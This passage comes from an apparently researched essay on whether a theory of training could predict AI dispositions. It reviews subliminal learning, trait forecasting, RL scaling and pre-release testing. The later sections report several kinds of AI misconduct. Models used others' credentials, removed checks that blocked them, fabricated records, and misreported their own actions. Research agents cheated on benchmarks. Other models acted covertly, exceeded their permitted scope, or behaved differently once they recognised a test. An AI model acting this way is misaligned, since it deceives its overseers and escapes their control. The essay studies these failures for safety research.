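Reading the data more carefully does not always help. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it names "cat" as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

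Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem as part of the explanation. It assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights and that training has moved the teacher's weights a small distance in some direction v. The student then learns to copy the teacher's outputs on some input x. If J describes how the network's output on x changes with its weights, the teacher's output has changed by about Jv. One gradient step on the squared difference between their outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

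v · JᵀJv = |Jv|²

which is never negative. So whatever the input is, copying the teacher moves the student the same way as the teacher or, at worst, sideways. If the teacher's step made it fonder of cats, the student's step will not make it less fond of them, to a first approximation, even if all it copies is numbers.

The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for other reasons, so its step need not be related to v. Cloud and colleagues tested this by pairing teachers and students built on different base models, and did not see the effect in those pairs.

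The theorem doesn't cover the cat experiment, because the teacher there had new instructions but unchanged weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, and that a student trained on the teacher's output learns that vector. In the paper's experiments, the student always learned the vector, but the trait did not always show up in its answers.

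Whether the trait shows up depends on details that the theorem does not cover. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each layer. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a student given the same system prompt as in training (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers. Without the prompt it did so in 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent before fine-tuning. Other work has found the effect in several families of models, though *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually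 take tens of thousands of examples.

The subliminal learning theorem is the closest a theorem about training has come to predicting a model's dispositions. It implies that data from a model with an unwanted trait may be unsafe for training a copy of that model, however harmless the data look. This is useful because developers often train models on other models' output. But the theorem doesn't predict how strong the trait will be, and it only helps developers who know that the model that produced the data has an unwanted trait.

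### Forecasting traits before fine-tuning

Other researchers skip the theory and look for signs of a trait in the model or the data. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors. They run a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, then subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction that represents the trait. A developer can check how strongly a training dataset points in this direction, as a warning that training on it may strengthen the trait. The method assumes that data the model represents as similar to the trait will push the model towards it, and needs no account of how training changes weights.

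Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried something similar on data that carry hidden preferences. They averaged a model's activations over the training data, added this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and used the answers as a forecast. On Qwen3-14B, this method gave the following shares of answers that named the target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
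| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but misses almost all of the change, and the fourth is badly wrong. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, which someone forecasting a new run could not do. Still, keyword searches of the data and GPT-4o's judgments detected nothing, so the activations hold information that the text does not show.

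Li and colleagues forecast only which prompts will bring out bad behaviour in an emergently misaligned model. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). They used the network layer with the strongest correlation and kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Their result would help a developer decide which prompts to test on a misaligned model, but it does not show whether a model will become misaligned.

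The strongest forecast of whether a model will go wrong comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each combination of model, dataset and failure, a forecaster must estimate how likely fine-tuning is to make the failure clearly more common. They fitted their forecaster on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets it had not seen.

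Their forecaster combines four numbers that are available before training:

- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier runs
- a language model's rating of how consistently the data push towards this failure
- the highest such rating that the data get for any failure
- how often the model already fails in this way

A simple statistical model, a logistic regression, turns the four into a probability. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.801. This means that, given a random case where the failure appeared and a random case where it did not, the regression assigns the first a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. Frontier language models that read the data and guessed scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

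The forecaster looks less impressive on its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better. It scored 0.134. Failures appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so someone who predicted a 22 per cent chance of failure every time would have scored about 0.17, which is not much worse.

The low scores of the language models in this test don't necessarily conflict with GPT-5.6 Sol's success in the study by Ye and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In Ye's study, the model was told that every dataset changed at least one of eight behaviours and had to name one. Chen and Lee's team asked whether a particular failure would appear at all, and usually it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right side effect in 86 per cent of trials, but it may still raise many false alarms when it screens ordinary data.

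Nearly all the forecaster's skill comes from the third number, the data's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour. This fits the finding that narrow flaws spread, and it means the forecaster mostly identifies dangerous datasets and does little to predict which failure will follow. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, and reinforcement learning may behave differently. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of how a model will behave. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, models usually gave better multiple-choice answers, but an automated audit of longer conversations found no clear benefit.

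These forecasts are fitted, in the sense used earlier for loss and learning rates. Chen and colleagues learned from past fine-tuning runs which datasets cause trouble, much as developers learn a scaling exponent from small models. But a scaling law follows a regular curve, and researchers have found nothing comparable for dispositions. Forecasts of this kind will be least reliable for new training methods and for failures nobody has listed, which is where alignment researchers most want help.

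### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues leave a model's goals to the psychology of networks, and say that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They illustrate this by asking the reader to write a formula that tells dogs from cats using only an image's pixel values. People invented deep learning because nobody could write such a formula, and a formula for honesty would surely be harder to write than one for dogs.

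They still think work at each level will help the others. They hope a theory of training could explain why a mechanism forms, much as evolution explains organs that anatomists had already described. Such a theory could also show when the assumptions of interpretability research hold, for instance that features correspond to directions in a network's activations and that a behaviour can be traced to a few parts.

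Lawrence Chan objects that learning mechanics is not meant to identify what any particular network has learned. Simon's group agrees that it isn't, but disagrees with him about whether a theory at the level of physics would eventually be of much use to people who study behaviour. The comparison with evolution helps Chan's case, perhaps unintentionally. A developer about to train a model needs to predict its behaviour, and evolutionary theory is much better at explaining the traits of existing species than at predicting those of future ones.

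Work on dispositions so far offers some support to each side. The forecasts closest to practical use rely on the data and the model's own activations, not on learning mechanics. This supports Chan's view. But the subliminal learning theorem starts from the same gradient step that theorists of training study, and it establishes something about a trait that nobody could have learned by reading the data. The persona experiments also give theory some support. If a disposition depends on a few directions that exist before fine-tuning, theorists might be able to predict how gradient steps move a network along them. They would still need interpretability researchers to find the directions and say what they mean.

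Chan's complaint applies less to singular learning theory, because its researchers study particular networks and the structures inside them. They have steered small transformers between two ways of checking parentheses, but nobody has yet used the theory to forecast a trait like those that emergent misalignment produces. A fair test of whether the theory can predict dispositions would be to use existing datasets to forecast such a trait before fine-tuning, and to do so more accurately than a logistic regression on four numbers.

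## Could the theory reach frontier training in time?

The best results in deep learning theory describe a single training run that starts from random weights and learns from a fixed dataset. Developers train frontier models in several stages and often redesign the later ones between models. To be useful for alignment, a theory would have to cover those stages before anyone builds a system whose misbehaviour would be irreversible.

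### What theorists leave out

Training in stages makes prediction harder. The timetable for a deep linear network assumes small random starting weights, and μP gives rules for scaling random starting weights and learning rates. But fine-tuning starts from the weights pretraining produced, and reinforcement learning often starts from the weights fine-tuning produced. To predict the last stage from the recipe alone, a theorist would first have to predict those intermediate weights or a good summary of them. Loss would be a poor summary, because models with similar loss can differ in rare behaviours that the next stage amplifies.

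Theorists can avoid part of this problem by measuring the pretrained model and predicting only what the next stage will do to it. Existing work on forecasting traits before fine-tuning already does this. But this approach can't provide a forecast before pretraining, when the recipe is easiest to change, and the experiments with stories about well-behaved AI suggest that pretraining text affects dispositions too.

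In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions create its training data. Suppose a model writes code, and in 1 per cent of its attempts it uses a trick that fools the automatic check. Suppose also that, because the trick earns more reward, each round of training multiplies the odds of the model using it by 1.5. After 10 rounds the model uses the trick in 37 per cent of attempts, and after 20 rounds in 97 per cent. If it had started at 0.1 per cent, the figures would be 5 and 77 per cent. A forecaster would have to know that the trick exists and, to within a fraction of a per cent, how often the model tries it before this training.

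Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a further challenge for their programme. They expect it to matter far more in future models than it did in RLHF. They warn that it may lead to internal representations that people find harder to read, sudden jumps to superhuman performance, and goals that carry over wrongly to new situations. They think theorists will need a Bayesian statistics for dependent data, because the standard form of singular learning theory (SLT) assumes independent samples. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, lists the feedback between a model and its data among the questions on which the institute knows of no prior work.

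Timaeus researchers have since made a start on reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, which measures how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that the local learning coefficient (LLC) plays the same role for an idealised learner choosing among strategies as it does in ordinary SLT. The theory then predicts that training will move from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. When they trained an agent in a gridworld, a small artificial environment made of squares, regret dropped in sharp steps while the LLC rose. This extends the theory, but a gridworld agent is much simpler than a language model that writes and runs code.

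Synthetic data, meaning text that models write to train other models, may lack the regularities shared by natural data that Simon and colleagues hope to build on. In many languages, for example, word frequencies follow a power law called Zipf's law, and images and sounds have their own power-law patterns. These regularities may partly explain why one training method works on so many tasks. Whether synthetic text keeps them depends on the model that wrote it, the prompts, and how developers filtered the output. The subliminal learning theorem covers one special case, in which the student model starts from the same weights as its teacher.

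Outside theorists also have to study training recipes that companies do not publish. They can test their ideas on open models and hope the results transfer, but they may not learn that a company has changed its method until long afterwards, if at all. Even published methods change quickly. Several parts of a reinforcement learning recipe that researchers at Meta and elsewhere assembled in late 2025 came from papers published earlier that year.

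### A regularity that survives

Their study gives the best reason to think that reinforcement learning is not hopelessly irregular. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set 1,000 problems aside and tracked the share of attempts at them that the model got right. With C for computing power, they found that this pass rate R follows

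R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if R₀ were 0.2, A were 0.6, B were 1 and C_mid were 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), the pass rate would be 0.4 at 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.5 at 30,000 and 0.56 at 90,000.

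In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and extended it to the end of training, and the measured pass rates stayed close to it. The same method worked on a larger model, where they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The curves also help developers choose between training recipes, since a recipe that looks better with little compute may level off at a lower pass rate.

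But a developer has to run a substantial part of the training before fitting the curve. Nobody can yet calculate the ceiling, A, from the recipe, and a small change to the recipe can shift it. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The curve also applies only to recipes that train stably, and some alternatives became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. This may be why the forecasters who tried to predict reward curves from real training runs did so much worse. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn and agentic training, in which a model takes many actions in an environment, to future work.

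The pass rate also measures performance only on problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, it kept improving after performance on separate mathematics benchmarks had stalled. A developer who watched only the predictable pass-rate curve would have missed the stall. The curve would be even less informative about whether a model had earned its reward honestly.

Some regularities also carry over from pretraining to post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss after pretraining strongly predicts its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, more closely than it predicts performance just before reinforcement learning starts. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language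 Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models with similar pretraining compute can differ greatly in reasoning and instruction following, and that choices in post-training and data selection further weaken the link between compute and capability. Both findings can be true if the relationship holds among models trained with a common recipe and weakens when the recipes differ.

Researchers have had to revise scaling laws before. As *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from fitted curves in 2020 that developers should increase model size faster than the amount of data, but later work found that the two should grow at the same pace. The 2026 study finds power laws for the best model size, batch size and learning rate in agents that learn to play a game, which suggests that such laws are common in reinforcement learning.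 So far researchers have only measured these laws, and a theory would have to derive them.

### Is a large network too complex for any theory?

Some critics think that no amount of time would be enough. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large AI models are complex systems like the weather or the brain, and that nobody explains such systems by following their smallest parts. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he shares the proponents' worries about advanced AI. They note that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, a compression of more than a billion to one. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

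The essay adds that any summary loses the edge cases, which is often where the risks lie. Its example is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but the components explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are criticising mechanistic interpretability, and their argument does not transfer directly to a theory of training. Such a theory need not compress the weights, because it could start from the architecture and the learning rule, which can be described briefly. The objection then applies to the data, which makes up most of the description of a training run, because nobody has a compact description of trillions of tokens of human writing. Even a compact description of training would not guarantee a quick way to predict the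 result. The quickest way to learn what some simple rules produce is to run them, and the same might be true of training for the details that alignment researchers care about.

Simon and colleagues reply with evidence that networks with different designs and data can end up alike. If they do, most of the details don't matter, and there may be a simple description of what the networks share. They cite the finding that convolutional networks, an older design for images, perform about as well as transformers when developers match the compute, data and training recipe. They also note that networks trained on photographs of objects learn similar representations to those trained on photographs of places. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that larger models might even be easier to understand, if the extra capacity lets them settle on simpler, shared structures.

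Universality helps with what all large models share, but alignment researchers often care about how they differ. Two models could have nearly identical internal representations of an auditor, yet only one might change its behavior when the auditor leaves.

The essay itself recommends looking for regularities at a higher level, like meteorologists who forecast the weather without tracing molecules. Simon and colleagues want to do much the same with aggregate quantities. Hendrycks's objection therefore counts less against learning mechanics than against attempts to describe every mechanism in a network. Edge cases remain a problem, though, because aggregates leave them out by design.

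Theorists need not explain a whole language model to be useful. Simon and colleagues point to "local theories" of single parts of the pipeline, and list scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters such as μP, optimisers that began as theoretical ideas, and a method of data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's answer. Scaling laws came from measurement, so they are a weak example, but μP has been used on large models. Data attribution is closest to what alignment researchers want. UK AISI asks for something similar for reinforcement learning. A theory that predicted how sensitive the weights are to particular data might help developers prevent collusion between models. UK AISI also asks whether the LLC, measured during training, could predict abrupt changes in a model's honesty. Theorists could work on either question without a full theory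 of pretraining.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the level of understanding safety requires may be out of reach. They take heart from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seemed less accessible than any other region of the universe, but studied it anyway. The comparison makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is, because gravity and hot gas determine most of a star's structure, and stars have no equivalent of training data. They also cite sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activations into readable features, as evidence that large models have structure people can understand. In March 2025 Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its work on this tool after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Those results show that a favoured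 tool for finding the structure was less useful than researchers had hoped, but not that the structure is absent.

### A decade of theory and a shorter deadline

The decade that Simon and colleagues allow for their ten open problems runs to about 2036. Four of the ten bear on what alignment researchers want to know:

- what a theory that captures natural data would look like
- whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense
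- how to define the features that a network learns
- in what sense different large models learn similar representations

The other six concern solvable models, infinite limits, hyperparameters, scaling exponents, the curvature of the loss, and optimisers. None of the ten is about a model's goals or honesty. Reinforcement learning appears only in a question about whether solvable models could usefully apply to it. Success in all ten by 2036 would be a great scientific achievement, but researchers would still have to extend the results to explain a language model's dispositions.

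The pace so far does not suggest that the theorists will finish early. Saxe and colleagues solved deep linear networks in 2014, and in 2026 Simon and colleagues still could not name a general framework for solving networks that are nonlinear both in how they learn and in what they compute. Watanabe has worked on SLT for more than two decades, but researchers did not use the LLC to find stages in a language model's training until 2024. The field has grown, and experiments on small networks take little compute, so progress may well be faster in the next decade. But Simon and colleagues say that major sciences need decades, which justifies patience with the field but gives little reason to expect results by a deadline.

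Forecasts of when AI systems will do most AI research without people, or most other human work, range from a few years to several decades. Resolution's founders plan around the next two to three years, which is near the early end. If they are right about the timing, human theorists working at their usual speed will not finish the theory in time. Alignment researchers could then use only the results theorists already have, or can soon get, about small parts of the training pipeline. Those results would most likely be used in post-training.

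If such systems arrive in the early or middle 2030s, the theory might arrive at the same time as the danger, and interpretability could come first. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in April 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Developers who could read a finished model's intentions would have less need to predict them from its training.

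The theory has a good chance of coming first only if such systems are at least 15 or 20 years away. But progress might take that long because present methods stop improving and researchers have to find new ones. A finished theory of today's training could then describe systems that developers no longer build. The extra time would be most useful if methods stay broadly the same and slower scaling or regulation delays progress.

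### What AI systems have done in mathematics

All of this assumes that people do the work. AI systems have become much better at mathematics in 2026, and they might help theorists finish sooner.

In February, OpenAI posted its model's attempts at ten research-level problems that mathematicians had set as a test, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, according to Quartz, the company announced solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. It released every proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. None of the proofs contained "sorry", the word Lean users write where a step is missing.

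OpenAI released far more in October. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* describes manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which an unreleased model produced when OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to about one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for roughly one problem in eleven. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of the results came from one agent answering one prompt.

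The original release had 722 manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, and revised fourteen others. By late November, only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the proofs that no computer had checked. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

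A Lean proof can still leave doubt about what somebody has proved. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, rests on sound mathematics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it.

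### From a proof to a theory that fits

Despite these doubts, the record suggests that AI systems could already help with the mathematical part of deep learning theory. For example, they could look for new solvable models or extend an analysis from full-dataset training to SGD. Checking their results would be quick where someone had written the claim in Lean.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a theory of deep learning also has to describe real networks. Many results in the field are mathematically sound but may not describe real networks well. Guarantees based on uniform convergence were correct but gave developers almost no information about large networks. The derivation of μP assumes conditions that real training violates, although the rule works. The theorem about subliminal learning is valid but doesn't cover the experiment in which a fondness for cats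 passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. Lean could certify all of these results, because it checks only the proofs and not whether their assumptions hold for a real network.

To judge whether a theory fits, researchers choose what to measure, train networks, compare the results with the prediction, and decide how far beyond the tested cases to trust it. AI systems can do much of this for small networks, where an experiment may take minutes and a program can record every weight. It is harder for frontier models. An AI model might produce a proof with three hours of heavy computing, but testing the curve it predicts might then require a 100,000 GPU-hour run like the one by Khatri and colleagues. Only a few companies could afford many such tests. The hardest predictions to test are about what a model will do in situations that nobody can safely stage, and faster theoretical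 work would not make them easier to stage.

Automated theorists will therefore probably make the fastest progress on loss, learning rates and other quantities that developers can measure easily, and alignment would benefit less at first. If an AI system that may be misaligned chooses the assumptions meant to describe its successor's training, people will also have to judge those assumptions themselves. The system's motives hardly matter for its proofs, which a simple program can check, as long as people have read the statements being proved.

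Simon and colleagues gave three answers to the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They say that theory is worth working on in the near term because it is already useful and will become more so. They think AI systems are unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and alone, and expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI. They also argue that people will need to oversee AI systems for safety, and that a theory people can follow would help them do so.

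Lawrence Chan considers this the weakest of their replies to sceptics, largely because he doubts that present theory is as useful as they believe. His doubt applies mainly to the first answer. The October manuscripts also weaken the second answer a little, at least for pure mathematics, because nearly all of them came from a single prompt and some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. Deep learning theory depends more on experiment and on choosing good concepts, so human theorists may remain important there for longer.

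The point about oversight is the strongest, but only if people can follow the theory. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of OpenAI's manuscripts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. An AI-written theory of training could be correct but just as hard to understand. Developers could still use its predictions, as they use scaling laws without knowing why they hold, but they would have little idea when the predictions might fail.

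## How far can tests and audits go without a theory?

Developers of frontier models work without a theory of training. They train a model, test its behaviour, search for faults the tests missed, correct those faults with more training, and test again. After release, they monitor the model and turn new failures into new tests. They also restrict what the model can access and do, so that undetected faults do less damage.

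OpenAI went through this cycle in 2026 with a model trained to work on one task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The model's persistence was part of the problem. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step, a 100-step test would catch it about 1 per cent of the time, but a 10,000-step job would include at least one such action about 63 per cent of the time.

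OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude from this that alignment needs a theory, whereas OpenAI combines several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. The simplest comes from a fixed set of tasks that the company reruns on each new model to check, for example, whether an agent attacks infrastructure outside its assignment or hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing. These tasks are good for comparing models, but each one tests for a failure that someone has already thought of.

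OpenAI also tests new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers take recent conversations, remove identifying details, and let the new model continue them. For agents, which act through software tools, a second language model simulates the tools' replies. OpenAI can then forecast the model's behaviour after release without a theory of training. The forecast comes in time to stop a release, though too late to help choose a training recipe.

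Tests can still miss rare failures. If testers replay 3,000 conversations and see no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, ten million real conversations would include about 10,000 failures.

To find failures that are rare, or too dangerous to wait for, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power and has them audit the model. An auditor agent changes the task or the environment, watches the response, and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These findings are evidence that audits can find serious faults, but OpenAI gives no rates for them, and they don't show how many faults audits miss.

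### Ten faults that AI agents reduced

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents much of the work of developing and testing fixes. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model on one graphics processor, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their code and results.

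Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one it closed on each benchmark, so an improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.04 have an ordinary average of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.22, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the geometric mean zero. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

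For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat the original models in almost all of the audits in which an AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

When the agents worked against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. This is an example of underspecification, and a more varied set of tests reduced it without a theory of why the narrow methods failed.

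Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

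Most of the experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. In an early trial closer to frontier practice, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model's alignment scores came close to those of the released Opus 4.8, but the trial measured only the same ten failures.

The larger limitation is that the agents worked on failures that were already "well-characterized", as the title puts it. People had noticed and named these failures and built benchmarks for them, so the agents had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues present this as a reason to automate such work first, since it is safer than work that relies on flawed human judgement to decide whether an answer is right. If a model behaved badly only when it predicted that nobody would check, the agents would have no score to improve until someone found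 a way to measure the behaviour.

Monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark or concealed a step that broke the rules. The 2.4 per cent is a minimum, since the monitors may have missed some cheating.

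### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

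Here the tests detected a change in a model's honesty before the public used it, which theorists cannot yet do. Anthropic had missed such a change in Opus 4.7. But the tests came after OpenAI had paid for the training, and presumably nobody there had expected the regression, since the company had been preparing to ship the model. OpenAI hopes to recover some of the cost by running more reinforcement learning on the same base model.

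Could a theory have predicted the problem? Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still keep it within its permitted scope. A rule of thumb that rewarding persistence weakens restraint would have suggested that the model's restraint would weaken, but not whether it would weaken enough for OpenAI to cancel a release. The rule also does not obviously explain the false reports.

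OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. If its researchers trace the regression to particular rewards or data, they could use that explanation to predict something about the next run. Tests that compare successive models may therefore be one of the better sources of evidence for a theory of dispositions, although outside theorists would need OpenAI to publish the details.

### Models that recognise a test

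Tests are useful only if models behave in them roughly as they do elsewhere. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They then taught versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. The company added that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results.

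In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn gives a sense of how fast this ability grew. He reported signs of test awareness in 1 to 2 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models reasoned about what the grader wanted or searched for files with names like "grader.py". Covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed the awareness and rarer when they induced it. So at least some of the good behaviour in tests depended on the model's belief that it was being tested.

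How much this matters depends on how often models notice a test without showing it. Suppose a model acts covertly only when it has not noticed the test, and testers measure a covert-action rate of 0.4 per cent across all tests. If the model noticed 20 per cent of the tests, its rate in the others would be 0.5 per cent. If it noticed 95 per cent, its rate in the others would be 8 per cent, more than half of o3's initial rate of 13 per cent.

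OpenAI later studied "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will monitor or reward its work. It found that models that do this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well just to pass tests. OpenAI thinks this is partly because of what the models believe the tests are for. For instance, a model that thinks a test is about finishing the job might ignore a warning that it would otherwise obey. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even where they got the rates of good behavior wrong.

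Alignment researchers predicted that models would learn to tailor their behaviour to the grader before anyone had observed it. They argued informally that if training rewards whatever the grader approves, it also rewards working out what the grader wants. No existing theory could have supplied a figure like 20.6 per cent. But a good theory of training would have one advantage over tests. It would forecast behaviour from the data and the rewards, so the forecast would not depend on whether the model could tell it was being watched. Testers have to make their environments more realistic for each generation of models, because more capable models are better at spotting artificial details.

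### Agents that reached real systems

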